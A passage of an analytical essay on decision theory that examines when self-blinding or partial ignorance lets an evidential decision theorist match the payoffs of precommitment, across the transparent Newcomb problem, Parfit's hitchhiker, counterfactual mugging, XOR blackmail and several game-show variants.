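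The probability that the agent is a simulation changes once it sees the box. If the box is full, the agent can't be the simulation with the empty box. It must be either the simulation with the full box or, if the predictor filled the real box, the real agent. The probability that it is a simulation is therefore at least one half.

The agent's probability of being a simulation is far higher than it needs to be to justify one-boxing. If the agent is real, taking one box loses it $1,000. If it is a simulation, taking one box can put $1,000,000 in front of its real counterpart. One-boxing is therefore better as long as the probability of being a simulation is above about one in a thousand, provided that the agent's choice settles whether the real box is full. With an empty default, its choice settles this only if it would also take one box after seeing that the box is empty. But an agent that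 sees an empty box may be a simulation too, so it has a similar reason to take one box.

An EDT agent can therefore take one box without the blindfold. A CDT agent, which the blindfold doesn't help, can also do so because a simulated choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

Drescher's argument needs several assumptions besides a predictor who runs indistinguishable copies. It sets aside agents that know they are strongly inclined towards one choice. If such an agent expects to take one box and sees that the box is full, what it sees is consistent with its being the real agent rather than a copy. This makes two-boxing more attractive and undermines its original inclination. Drescher was also unsure whether EDT and CDT agents would recognise that all their copies choose alike in the same situation, though the argument may not need this.

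The agent must also care, if it is a simulation, about the money its real counterpart gets. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post that argues similarly for one-boxing in the standard problem, assumes that an agent that knew it was a simulation would try to maximise its real counterpart's utility, and says this assumption may be where the theory fails. If a simulated agent wants only the money in its own simulated room, it will take both boxes, and the predictor will leave the real box empty.

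## Which commitments can ignorance reproduce?

An agent that commits in advance can plan to do one thing if it sees a full box and another if it sees an empty one. An agent that chooses not to look can't follow such a plan, because it doesn't know which box it faces. Nothing forces it to follow a plan either, so it will do only what it prefers at the time. In general, then, self-blinding can stand in for a commitment only if the commitment requires the same act whatever the agent would have seen, and the agent prefers that act without looking.

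### A test for blinding

Sort the situations that the agent might be in into groups, putting two situations in the same group if the agent couldn't tell them apart. Blinding reproduces a policy if:

- the policy prescribes a single act for all the situations in each group, and
- EDT favours that act, given what the agent knows when it is in that group.

If *G* is what the agent knows in some group, the probabilities that EDT uses there are Pr(*K* | *A* and *G*).

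In the transparent Newcomb problem, a blindfold puts the full-box and empty-box situations in the same group. The policy of taking one box whatever it contains passes the test, provided the predictor responds to what the agent does while blindfolded. The policy of taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty fails, because it prescribes two acts for one group. Without the blindfold, each situation has its own group, so the agent could follow any of the four policies. But EDT favours taking both boxes in each situation, so the other three policies fail.

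So information can help the agent by letting it vary its act with the situation, but it can also hurt the agent by removing its reason to do what it would have committed itself to do.

In the modified EDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe, the agent ignores its observations when it chooses a policy. A blindfolded agent also has no observations to condition on, but it chooses a single act rather than a policy. That is enough if the best policy prescribes the same act whatever the agent would have seen, because choosing that act then amounts to choosing the policy.

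### Why free commitment does at least as well

Ahmed and Salow defend Conditionality, the principle that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can freely do so. This principle explains why a blindfold can't do better than a free commitment in these problems.

Suppose an agent is going to bet on heads or tails, and can let its bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. It now has four options: heads whatever the weather, tails whatever the weather, heads only if it rains, or tails only if it rains. These include the two bets it could have made anyway, so the best of the four must be at least as good as the best of those two. The proof of Conditionality is just this observation in general form. If *M* is the original list of acts and *M*\* is the list of ways to make the choice depend on the answer, then

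the maximum of V over *M* ≤ the maximum of V over *M*\*,

because *M*\* includes everything in *M*. V can be expected utility or any other measure that ranks the acts as the agent does.

Ahmed and Salow imagine a computer that places the bet and can detect what the coin is made of, which the agent can't observe. The agent can program the computer to bet one way on one kind of coin and the other way on another, without having to learn which kind it is.

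In the transparent problem, an agent that can bind itself chooses from four policies, while a blindfolded agent chooses between two acts. Each act corresponds to the policy of taking it whatever the box contains, so the best commitment is at least as good as the best blind act. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make a similar comparison between decision theories in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An agent that chooses policies can always behave like one that conditions on its observations, but the reverse isn't true.

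This comparison assumes that the payoffs depend only on the agent's behaviour, meaning what it does or would do in each situation. If a predictor refused to fill the box for anyone who had signed a contract, a blindfolded agent would do much better than one bound by contract, even if both took one box. The comparison also assumes that making the commitment doesn't itself lower the agent's payoff. If binding lowers it a great deal and a blindfold doesn't lower it at all, the blindfold may be the better choice.

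Ahmed and Salow show that Good's theorem follows from Conditionality and two assumptions. The first is that an observation always gives the complete answer to some question the agent could have specified beforehand. The second is that choosing after learning an answer leads to the same result as deciding beforehand what to choose for each possible answer. They argue that neither assumption is obviously true, and give a counterexample to each.

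Their case against the assumption about observations involves a clock with one hand and no markings. The hand points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance tells the agent the direction only to within one place. For 60 cents each, the agent can buy a bet that pays $1 if the number is odd and a bet that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, it wants neither. If the hand points to 52, a glance leaves 51, 52 and 53 open. Two of these are odd, so the agent buys the bet on odd and loses. This happens wherever the hand points, so the agent should expect to do worse if it looks. The positions left open when the hand points to 52 overlap with those left open when it points to 53, so a glance doesn't give the complete answer to any question.

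The other case uses a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Many people would rather have $5 million if the number is from 2 to 11 than $1 million if it is from 1 to 11. But they would also rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble that pays $5 million on 2 to 11, $1 million on 12 to 100, and nothing on 1. Suppose they can first find out whether the number is above 11. If it isn't, both choices are between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million unless the number is 1. Their preference must then be the same in both choices, so in at least one they would be willing to give up the option they originally preferred. If they don't find out, they keep to that option without binding themselves to it.

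Neither counterexample involves a predictor, but the transparent Newcomb problem does. In that problem, the agent learns exactly what is in the second box, so the difficulty with the clock doesn't arise. An EDT agent deciding beforehand would choose to take only the second box if it was full and both boxes if it was empty. After looking, it takes both in either case. So here, too, choosing after learning the contents gives a different result from deciding beforehand how to respond to them.

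### Two kinds of prediction

Whether EDT favours one-boxing behind a blindfold depends on what the predictor predicts. She might predict the agent's conduct, which is what it will in fact do, blindfolded or not. Or she might predict its response to sight, which is what it would do if it saw the contents, whether or not it ever looks. A blindfold changes the agent's conduct but not its response to sight.

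Suppose the predictor fills the box only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. An EDT agent would take both boxes on seeing it, and knows this about itself. It therefore thinks that the box has a 1% chance of being full, whatever it does behind the blindfold. Its expected payoffs are:

One-boxing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

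The agent takes both boxes and gains nothing from the blindfold. One-boxing fails the test because EDT no longer favours it. Committing beforehand would still be worth $979,010 to the agent, because it would change how the agent responds to seeing a full box.

Yudkowsky and Soares define the transparent Newcomb problem in terms of what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes. Taken literally, this definition makes the blindfold worthless, which conflicts with their remark that an EDT agent would pay for one. The remark is correct if the predictor bases its prediction on what the agent actually does.

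Defining the problem by how an agent would respond to seeing the contents keeps it coherent when the agent can see them. This precaution is unnecessary if the agent is blindfolded, because it then can't falsify the prediction by taking one box exactly when the million is missing. The problem can instead use a prediction of what the agent will actually do.

If the agent doesn't know which kind of prediction it faces, the blindfold is still a good bet. Let *s* be the probability that the predictor goes by conduct. If the agent takes one box without looking, the probability that the box is full is 0.01 + 0.98 × *s*, so one-boxing is worth

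$10,000 + *s* × $980,000.

Two-boxing is worth $11,000 as before, so the agent takes one box if *s* is above 1 in 980. If it thinks the two kinds of prediction are equally likely, wearing the blindfold is worth $500,000.

### The ten dollars that a blindfold can't get

The table below gives an EDT agent's expected payoff in four problems, assuming the predictor bases her predictions on the agent's conduct. Her predictions are right 99% of the time in the transparent problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, and always right in counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail.

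| | With sight | Blindfolded | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,010 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $10,000 | $989,010 | $989,010 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $0 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| XOR blackmail | −$10,990 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |

To compare the three columns in the transparent problem, we need a prediction rule that applies to agents with and without blindfolds. Suppose the predictor asks what the agent will do if the second box is full, taking into account whether it will be wearing a blindfold. This question has one correct answer for each agent. "Will it take one box?" is too imprecise, because if an agent has committed itself to taking one box only when the second box is full, the predictor will be right whether she fills the box or leaves it empty.

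The blindfolded agent takes one box whatever the box contains, so it misses the money that the best commitment gains from the predictor's errors. If the predictor is right with probability *r*, the difference is (1 − *r*) × $1,000, which is $10 at 99% accuracy, $400 at 60%, and zero if she is never wrong. At 99%, an agent would choose the blindfold over the best commitment if binding itself cost over $10 more than the blindfold.

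Commitment and evidence are easy to confuse in the standard problem because both favour one-boxing. Schwarz reports that students defended one-boxing by arguing that committing to it would make the million likely to be there. Many eventually agreed that this reasoning also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, a case in which EDT recommends taking both.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert and has no cash. A driver will take it to the city if she expects it to withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She can't force it to pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether it will. The agent values being rescued at $1,000,000.

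An EDT agent that knows it is in the city doesn't pay, because paying would only lose it $1,000. The driver usually foresees this and leaves the agent behind. With a 1% chance of rescue, the agent's prospects are worth $10,000. If it had bound itself to pay, they would be worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is equivalent to one-boxing in the transparent problem, since each means giving up $1,000 after receiving something worth $1,000,000. They wonder why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Perhaps it is because refusing to pay betrays someone who saved the agent's life, while taking the extra $1,000 merely outwits a predictor.

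Ignorance helps only if the agent must decide whether to pay without knowing whether the driver has rescued it. Suppose the agent has a fever and can't tell whether it is lying in her car or still in the desert. It can authorise a $1,000 transfer on its phone, which will go through only if the phone reaches the city. The driver has already decided whether to take the agent, but authorising the transfer is evidence that she expected it to do so and took it. Authorising is worth $989,010 and refusing is worth $10,000, so the agent authorises the transfer and does as well as if it had bound itself to pay.

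This time the blindfolded agent doesn't fall $10 short, because the phone distinguishes between the two situations for it, much as Ahmed and Salow's computer distinguishes between coins. If the transfer went through wherever the phone was, authorising it would be worth only $989,000. A selfish driver would also have no reason to rescue the agent, since she could leave it in the desert and be paid anyway.

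Authorising the payment before the driver decides is an ordinary commitment, but an agent that waits until it recognises the city will refuse to pay. The agent must also be unable to cancel the transfer after arriving, because it would then want to. Outside a thought experiment, almost everyone would notice whether they had left the desert.

This arrangement works only if the driver predicts the agent's actual conduct. If she goes by what the agent would do on finding itself in the city, authorising the payment while feverish doesn't help. But a driver who wants her fare cares about whether she will get the money, and she has little reason to ask what the agent would do on finding itself in the city, since it will already have authorised the payment by the time it recognises the city.

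We can't always infer from the predictor's motive whether it cares about conduct or the response to sight. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, gives a version with a $10,000 fare and worries that gratitude and promise-keeping may distort our judgement of it. He suggests replacing the driver with a mean, non-conscious AI that demands that the agent burn the money, and that destroys itself before the agent reaches the cash machine. This AI has no use for the money, so the description of the problem has to specify which of the two it cares about.

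Carlsmith also considers a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which the philosopher William MacAskill has defended. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of each option's payoff should choose the option with the highest payoff. An agent that knows it is safe in the city and still pays violates the principle. The feverish agent doesn't, because it isn't certain of either option's payoff.

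### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $100. On heads, she gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid on tails.

An EDT agent that knows the coin landed tails refuses, because paying would lose it $100 and the $10,000 is no longer possible. The predictor knows this and gives it nothing on heads either, so its expected payoff is zero. Committing itself to pay before the toss would be worth

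0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

An agent that doesn't know how the coin landed can get the same amount. Suppose the predictor asks it to authorise her to take $100 if the coin landed tails. Authorising this is evidence that she predicted the agent would, so EDT values it at $4,950 and refusing at nothing. Authorising isn't evidence about how the coin landed, only about what the predictor will pay if it landed heads, which no longer matters to the agent once it learns that the coin landed tails.

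The request itself must not reveal the result. If the predictor asks only when the coin lands tails, an agent that knows this can work out how the coin landed and will refuse. She therefore has to ask on heads too, though not every time. Let *h* be the probability that she asks on heads, and suppose she always asks on tails. Once she has asked the agent, authorising the payment is worth

(*h* × $10,000 − $100) / (1 + *h*).

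This is positive if *h* is above 1 in 100, so the agent will authorise the payment even if it is nearly 99% confident that the coin landed tails. It would refuse if it knew for certain that the coin landed tails.

The predictor must also base her decision on what the agent will do when it doesn't know the result. If she gives the $10,000 only to agents that would pay after being told the coin landed tails, ignorance doesn't help. The agent would then need a policy of paying even when it knows it can't benefit.

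### XOR blackmail

An EDT agent facing XOR blackmail does worse if it reads its mail. The agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000, and it thinks there is a 1% chance that this is true. A perfect predictor finds out whether it is true. She then sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either the house has termites or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both (XOR is short for "exclusive or"). The letter explains this rule, and the agent knows that the predictor is honest.

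After reading the letter, an EDT agent reasons that if it pays, the house has no termites, and if it refuses, the house has them. It would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so it pays. But paying does nothing to the termites. The expected costs of the two policies are:

Pay on receiving the letter: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Never pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

An agent that pays receives the letter whenever it has no termites, which is 99% of the time. An agent that refuses receives it only when it has termites. Carlsmith imagines a predictor who tries this every day. The EDT agent receives many letters and would receive far fewer if it stopped paying, but each time it opens one, it has the same reason to pay as before.

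An agent can reproduce the commitment never to pay by leaving all its mail unread. The best policy is to keep the $1,000 whether or not a letter has come, so the agent doesn't need to know which is the case. EDT also favours keeping the money. If the agent doesn't know whether the letter has arrived, sending $1,000 is no evidence about the termites, and the house has a 1% chance of having them either way. Paying would cost $11,000 in expectation and not paying would cost $10,000. The agent therefore keeps its money, and saves $990 in expectation compared with reading its mail.

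Leaving mail unread works for either kind of prediction. If the predictor goes by what the agent would do on reading the letter, she will send it whenever the house has no termites, but it will do no harm because the agent won't open it. The tickle objection doesn't apply, because the strategy doesn't rely on the agent's act being evidence of anything. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent that has read the letter will pay even if it fully understands its own motives.

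But the agent may pay even if the letter stays sealed. If it recognises the envelope and knows what it contains, it can reason as if it had read the letter. Even a suspicious envelope may be enough. Suppose the blackmail letter would come in a plain envelope, and that on 90% of the days when it doesn't come, some other letter arrives in a similar envelope. If the agent responds to a plain envelope by paying, the probability of termites is about 0.90%, and if it doesn't pay, the probability is about 1.11%. The difference is worth $2,090 to the agent, so it sends the $1,000. It ignores the envelope only if similar ones arrive on at least about 95% of the other days. A hint that would make no difference in Newcomb's problem can therefore make the agent pay here, so the agent should have no idea what mail has come.

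The stakes are higher in Evidential Blackmail, an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein. A researcher demands $100 million from an agent that will lose $150 million if a company it has invested in has a scandal. The chance of a scandal is 0.4%. The agent's expected cost is $100.2 million if it reads the mail and pays, and $0.6 million if it never reads the mail.

Ignoring one's mail is not always safe, however. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information about both herself and the agent unless the agent pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An EDT agent that reads the demand pays. If the agent never reads its mail and she predicts this, she doesn't start the program, and the agent loses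 nothing. But if she considers only what the agent would do if it read the demand, she starts the program, the agent misses the deadline, and both lose $1,000,000. To protect herself, she should therefore predict whether the agent will actually pay, which depends on whether it will read the demand.

Carlsmith describes another predictor, who writes to everyone once a year. She puts termites in a house unless she predicts that its owner will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter. An EDT agent that reads the letter pays and keeps its house free of termites. An agent that never opens its mail and doesn't know about the scheme gets termites.

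### Learning the coin but not the contents

Sometimes an agent needs to know one fact and remain ignorant of another. The following example, which is not from the literature, illustrates this. There are two closed boxes and a loose $1,000. A fair coin picks one of the boxes, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in it if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. The other box stays empty. The agent can take only one of the boxes, with or without the $1,000. The predictor is right 99% of the time about what the agent will do if the chosen box is full, and she takes into account how much the agent will know.

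If the agent learns nothing, it leaves the $1,000 and guesses which box to take. The million is there 99% of the time, and the guess is right half the time, so this is worth

0.5 × 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $495,000.

Taking the $1,000 as well would lower the expected payoff to $6,000. The agent correctly prefers to leave the $1,000, but it doesn't know which box to take. A contract to leave the $1,000 wouldn't help, because the agent would still have to guess the box.

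If the agent sees into both boxes, it takes the $1,000 whatever it sees. The predictor anticipates this, so the agent's expected payoff is $11,000.

The agent does best by learning how the coin landed but not what is in the boxes. It then takes the box the coin picked and leaves the $1,000, a policy worth $990,000. This is partial blinding, which means arranging to learn some facts about the situation and not others. It passes the test because the agent can tell heads from tails, as it needs to, but can't tell a full box from an empty one. If the agent could bind itself and see everything, it would get only $10 more, by taking the $1,000 when both boxes are empty.

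An EDT agent in this problem would therefore pay up to $495,000 to learn how the coin landed, and then up to $979,000 to avoid seeing inside the boxes.

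## What if the best policy depends on what the agent sees?

In the coin game, the agent could safely learn how the coin had landed, because the predictor had no control over that. The problem is harder when the best policy depends on how much money is in each box, because seeing the money also leads the agent to choose badly. The four-box game in *Two New Newcomb Variants* is an example.

Four superintelligent hosts run a game show with four transparent boxes. Each box starts with $1 and belongs to one host, who wins if the player takes it. Before the player comes on, each host may put $100 into any or all of the boxes except its own. The hosts can predict how the player will choose, and each cares only about winning.

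An agent that sees the money takes the fullest box, whether it follows EDT or CDT. A host that added $100 would make a rival's box more attractive than its own, so no host adds anything and the agent leaves with $1.

Suppose instead that the agent has committed to taking a box with the least money, breaking ties at random. Each host now wants its rivals' boxes to be full, so it puts $100 in each of the three, and every box holds $301, the most it can hold. If a host withheld $100 from one rival, that rival's box would hold only $201 and the agent would take it, so the host's own chance of winning would fall from 1/4 to zero. The $1 and $301 figures come from eva_.

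An FDT agent also gets $301 without having to commit itself, an ability that *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls "costless commitment".

A completely blindfolded agent can't follow the policy of taking the emptiest box, because it wouldn't know which box that was. The hosts also have no reason to add money, since nothing they do would affect the agent's choice. To give them a reason, the agent must let the money influence its choice without learning so much that it takes the fullest box.

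### Weighing the boxes in pairs

The EDT agent in eva_'s story puts on a blindfold before it walks on stage. It weighs the two boxes on the left together, then the two on the right, to find out how much money each pair holds. It then takes a random box from the heavier pair, or any of the four at random if the pairs weigh the same.

A host therefore has a 1/2 chance of winning if its pair is heavier, a 1/4 chance if the pairs are equal, and no chance if its pair is lighter. Each of the four hosts puts $100 in its partner's box and nothing in the other two, to make its pair heavier. Each box then holds $101, and each pair holds $202. If a host kept its $100, its pair would hold $102 against the other pair's $202, and it would be certain to lose. The agent leaves with $101, as eva_ calculates.

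If the agent took from the lighter pair instead, it would get $201. This figure isn't in the thread, but it follows from the same reasoning. Each host would want the other pair to be heavier, so it would put $100 in each of that pair's boxes and nothing in its partner's. Every box would then receive $100 from two hosts. A host that gave money to its partner, or withheld it from either box in the other pair, would make its own pair heavier and lose.

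One reader of the post suggested choosing the pairs at random on stage and again taking from the lighter pair. The hosts act before then, so none of them knows which rival will be its partner. Each rival is twice as likely to be in the other pair as in the host's own. The reader calculated that every host would then give to all three rivals, and the agent would get $301.

The reader compared hosts that give to every rival with hosts that give to none, but a host might also withhold from just one or two. If the other hosts give all they can, its chances are:

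| Rivals it withholds $100 from | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 1/4 |
| One | 1/6 |
| Two | 1/6 |
| Three | 0 |

If a host withholds from one rival, that rival's box is always in the lighter pair. The host's box is also in that pair a third of the time, and the agent then takes it half the time, so the host's chance of winning is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the host withholds from two rivals, the pairs balance in two of the three pairings. In the third, the two rivals' boxes are together in the lighter pair and the host can't win. Overall, its chance is again 1/6. No host gains by withholding, so the reader's figure of $301 is still correct.

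The hosts must be unable to foresee the pairing. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) relies on a similar assumption in a problem where Death tries to predict which of two cities an agent will flee to. If the agent has a coin that even Death can't predict, EDT recommends using it to choose the city.

But the plan can still work if the hosts know something about the pairing. Suppose they think that one pairing has probability *q* and that the other two are equally likely. A host that withholds $100 from its expected partner then wins with probability *q*/2, which is less than 1/4 as long as *q* is below 1/2. If *q* is above 1/2, the hosts withhold from their expected partners, and the agent gets $201, as it would with fixed pairs.

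### Would the agent take from the lighter pair?

The plan works only if the agent would really take from the lighter pair. The table shows what the agent gets in each case, assuming the hosts foresee which pair it would choose.

| | Takes from the heavier pair | Takes from the lighter pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | $101 | $201 |
| Random pairs | $1 | $301 |

The $1 isn't in the thread either. If the agent takes from the heavier of two random pairs, any $100 a host gives is twice as likely to help the other pair as its own, so the hosts give nothing. An agent that chooses the pairs at random but then prefers the heavier one does as badly as if it had looked in the boxes.

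At first, eva_ thought that an EDT agent would prefer the heavier pair. Suppose one host has withheld $100 from one rival, and the scale shows $602 for one pair and $502 for the other. A random box from the heavier pair is worth $301 on average, and one from the lighter pair is worth $251. The agent knows both totals, so its choice gives it no further evidence about them, as MacDermott and colleagues observe about the second box in the transparent Newcomb problem. It therefore takes a box from the heavier pair. The hosts foresee this, so they don't fill the boxes.

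The reader replied that the agent's choice would be evidence about which mistake a host had made. If the agent takes from the lighter pair, the hosts probably expected this and filled the boxes, apart from one host's mistake. If that host withheld a single $100, the lighter pair has one box with $201 and one with $301, so a random box from it is worth $251 on average. If the agent takes from the heavier pair, the hosts probably expected that and left the boxes nearly empty. The reader supposed that one host had mistakenly given $100 to every rival, which would put $101 in each box of the heavier pair. If the host had mistakenly given only a single $100, the average would be $51. Taking from the lighter pair looks better in both cases. eva_ was persuaded, but added that the agent must learn only which pair is heavier, as it would from a balance, because exact weights would reveal how much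 money each pair held. eva_ still ended the reply with "I think?"

This reasoning assumes that the hosts are good at predicting what the agent will do when the balance tips. Let *r* be the probability that they predicted this correctly, and suppose the balance tipped because one host gave or withheld a single $100 by mistake. Then the agent's expected payoffs are:

Lighter pair: *r* × $251 + (1 − *r*) × $1

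Heavier pair: *r* × $51 + (1 − *r*) × $301

The agent takes from the lighter pair if *r* is above 60%.

It is hard to say what *r* should be, because the balance should never tip. If the hosts expect the agent to take from the lighter pair, they fill every box, so the pairs weigh the same. But they fill the boxes only because of what the agent would do if one pair were lighter.

*Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Rasmusen 2005) describes this difficulty in game theory. When something happens that had probability zero, a player can't use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe, because that would require dividing by zero. The player has to assume something about how such mistakes arise. In one example, firms stay out of a market because the firm already there would fight them. It would fight because it believes that weak firms enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones.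 No firm ever enters, so nothing contradicts this belief, but Rasmusen sees no justification for it.

The EDT agent's belief about the hosts seems easier to justify. If one host accidentally dropped $100 in the wrong place, the others may still have predicted the agent correctly. If one host instead predicted wrongly, the lighter pair is still better. Each box in that pair holds $201 if the other three hosts expected the agent to take from it, while each box in the heavier pair holds only $101 if they expected the agent to take from that one. The agent would change its mind only if the tipped balance made it doubt that the hosts in general could predict it. So the $301 is plausible, but it depends on a belief that the agent never gets to test.

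### Can a causal decision theorist do the same?

If a CDT agent learns the rules after the hosts have acted, it has no reason to use the scale. The money is already in the boxes, and weighing them in pairs would give it less information than looking. So it looks, and because the hosts foresaw this, it gets $1.

If a CDT agent learns the rules before the hosts act, it can arrange to learn only the total in each of two fixed pairs, and it will then take from the heavier pair. The hosts foresee this and give money to their partners, so the agent gets $101. Setting up the weighing early causes the hosts to add money, which gives a CDT agent a reason to do it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay describes the same timing limit for CDT agents that adopt a new decision theory, since the change helps only with predictions made after it.

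But the CDT agent must also bind itself to staying partly ignorant by making sure that it can't look later, although it remains free to choose any box. Once the hosts have acted, looking can't reduce the amounts and might reveal that one box holds more than its partner. The agent would therefore lift the blindfold if it could, and the hosts would know this. An EDT agent leaves the blindfold on voluntarily because lifting it would be evidence that the boxes held less.

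A balance that hides the amounts won't get the CDT agent $301. The agent doesn't treat its choice as evidence about what the hosts did, so it takes from the heavier pair if the balance tips.

Economists have studied ordinary cases in which an agent's ignorance leads others to act in ways that benefit it. In another of Rasmusen's examples, a firm earns 300 by fighting a weak rival, nothing by fighting a strong one, and 50 by sharing the market with either. If it can't tell which kind of rival it faces and thinks both equally likely, it expects 150 from fighting. It would fight any rival that entered, so even strong rivals stay out. If it could recognise a strong rival, it would share the market, and the strong rival would enter.

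A buyer can use ignorance to get a lower price. *Robust Pricing with Refunds* (2018) describes a seller who knows that the buyer will be fully informed and sets a price that takes the buyer's entire gain. The buyer does better by committing to learn only some of the facts about the product, perhaps by delegating the research to someone else. A CDT agent could likewise give its scale to an assistant before the hosts act, with instructions to report only the totals for each pair.

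Libgober (2026), in *Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn*, points out that such an arrangement can be fragile. In Roesler and Szentes's standard model, the buyer chooses her information so that the seller is indifferent between a low price and several higher ones, and he charges the low one. But if he thinks favourable information is even slightly more likely than she does, he may charge the highest price and leave her with no gain. Libgober finds that a buyer worried about this should choose information that gives the seller a firmer reason not to raise the price, even though she then pays somewhat more.

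The agent in the four-box game could face a similar trade-off. Suppose it uses a scheme that isn't in the thread, where it weighs three boxes together and the fourth separately, and takes one of the three at random if their average is higher. If the three hosts give each other all they can, the agent gets $201 without having to prefer a lighter group. But a single $100 among the three boxes is enough to beat the fourth, which has only $1. Once one host has given $100, the others lose nothing by withholding theirs, so the agent can count on only about $34. Two fixed pairs pay $101 at most, but each host has a definite reason to contribute, because it will lose if it doesn't.

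### Why would the hosts add any money?

Some readers of *Two New Newcomb Variants* objected that the hosts might never add money. If the hosts are identical and know it, each can expect the others to do whatever it does, so each wins a quarter of the time whatever they all do. If they even slightly prefer to keep their money, every box will hold $1 and the agent's policy won't matter. This is as much a problem for an agent that commits itself as for one that uses a scale.

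One reader asked whether eva_ was assuming that the hosts follow CDT. The calculations above do assume that each host treats the others' gifts as fixed when it considers changing its own. In reply, eva_ said that FDT gives no definite answer when identical opponents know they will draw, but that playing well still seems better than playing badly on purpose. This seems reasonable if the gifts are free, but it doesn't explain why identical hosts would pay for them.

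If the hosts do have to pay, they need to value winning highly, even if each treats the others' gifts as fixed. For all the gifts in each scheme to be worthwhile, winning must be worth more than:

| The agent's scheme | What it gets | Required value of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier of two fixed pairs | $101 | $400 |
| Lighter of two fixed pairs | $201 | $800 |
| Commitment to the emptiest box | $301 | $1,200 |
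| Lighter of two random pairs | $301 | $2,400 |

Random pairs require the most because a host that withholds from two rivals saves $200 and lowers its chance of winning by only 1/12. So if winning is worth $2,000 to each host, a committed agent can still get $301, but the agent with the balance can't.

Other outcomes are possible even if the gifts are free. Suppose the agent can see the money and three hosts have each put $100 in the fourth host's box. The agent takes that box and gets $301, and none of the three could have changed its choice by keeping its own $100. Similarly, if three hosts all withhold from the fourth, an agent committed to the emptiest box gets only $1. Both outcomes fail a test devised by the game theorist Reinhard Selten and explained by Rasmusen. To pass, each player's strategy must still be best when the other players might occasionally make mistakes. The hosts' strategies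 wouldn't be, because a host's own $100 could then decide which box the agent took.

Another reader suggested that the hosts could make commitments too. Suppose there are only two hosts, and host A commits to putting nothing in host B's box. The agent can still get about $101 with a policy of almost always taking A's box, but taking it slightly less often the more money it contains. That gives B a reason to put $100 in A's box. B would have done better to make the same commitment as A, because it would then have had an even chance of winning, and the agent would have got only $1. B therefore loses by waiting to read the agent's mind, contrary to eva_'s claim that the hosts compete only with each other and lose nothing by waiting. The $301 depends on the hosts responding to the agent's policy without first committing to give nothing.

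### Five boxes and four grenades

In eva_'s other game, four hosts each bet on which of five transparent boxes the player will take, and compete to make the most successful predictions. Each host has $100 and a grenade, and puts each in a box without the other hosts knowing where. A player that takes a box with a grenade in it dies. The player can see what is in every box, who put it there, and which box each host bet on.

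A CDT agent takes the box with the most money among those without a grenade. The hosts expect this, so each puts its $100 in a random box, bets on that box, and puts its grenade in a different one. The post says that the agent gets about $152 on average, but it doesn't show the calculation. The figure turns out to be exact if every choice is random:

| Boxes with a grenade | Probability | Average in the fullest safe box |
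|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8% | $212.50 |
| Two | 22.4% | $187.50 |
| Three | 57.6% | $154.69 |
| Four | 19.2% | $100.00 |

Weighting the averages by their probabilities gives $152.

The FDT agent gets more by rewarding hosts that cooperate. A host cooperates by putting its grenade in box 5 and its $100 in box 1 or box 2. The agent refuses any box that an uncooperative host has bet on. Of the rest, it takes the one that the most cooperative hosts have bet on, and it would do this even if the box contained a grenade. A host that doesn't cooperate can't win, so they all do, and each chooses between boxes 1 and 2 at random. The money is split $400 to nothing with probability 1/8, $300 to $100 with probability 1/2, and evenly with probability 3/8. The fuller box therefore holds

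1/8 × $400 + 1/2 × $300 + 3/8 × $200 = $275,

which is eva_'s figure.

A reader who had expected $100 and $200 later realised that they had assumed the agent would choose at random among the acceptable boxes. The same reader asked why FDT couldn't get all $400 into box 1 by taking that box almost every time, with a chance that rises slightly with each dollar in it. eva_ pointed out that the hosts are competing with each other. If they all bet on box 1, they are all right or all wrong together, so none of them gains by making the agent more likely to take it, whereas using two boxes gives them something to compete over.

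Another reader proposed a different stable outcome, in which two hosts put their grenades in box 1 and bet on box 2, while the other two do the reverse. eva_ replied that one of these hosts could do better by putting its grenade in box 5 and its $100 in box 1 or 2, and betting on box 3 or 4. It would then be the only cooperative host, and the FDT agent would take its box. But eva_ suspected that the policy still had other problems, so the $275 is less certain than the arithmetic used to calculate it.

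The post gives the EDT agent no blindfold strategy for this game. The agent looks at the boxes, takes the best safe one, and gets $152, like the CDT agent. The hosts cooperate only if a grenade can't scare the agent away from a rival's box, but an EDT agent that sees a grenade will avoid it. Hiding the grenades but showing the bets might not help, because the agent could guess that an uncooperative host had put its grenade in a box that host hadn't bet on. If everything were hidden, the agent couldn't tell which hosts had cooperated.

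### Asking an adviser

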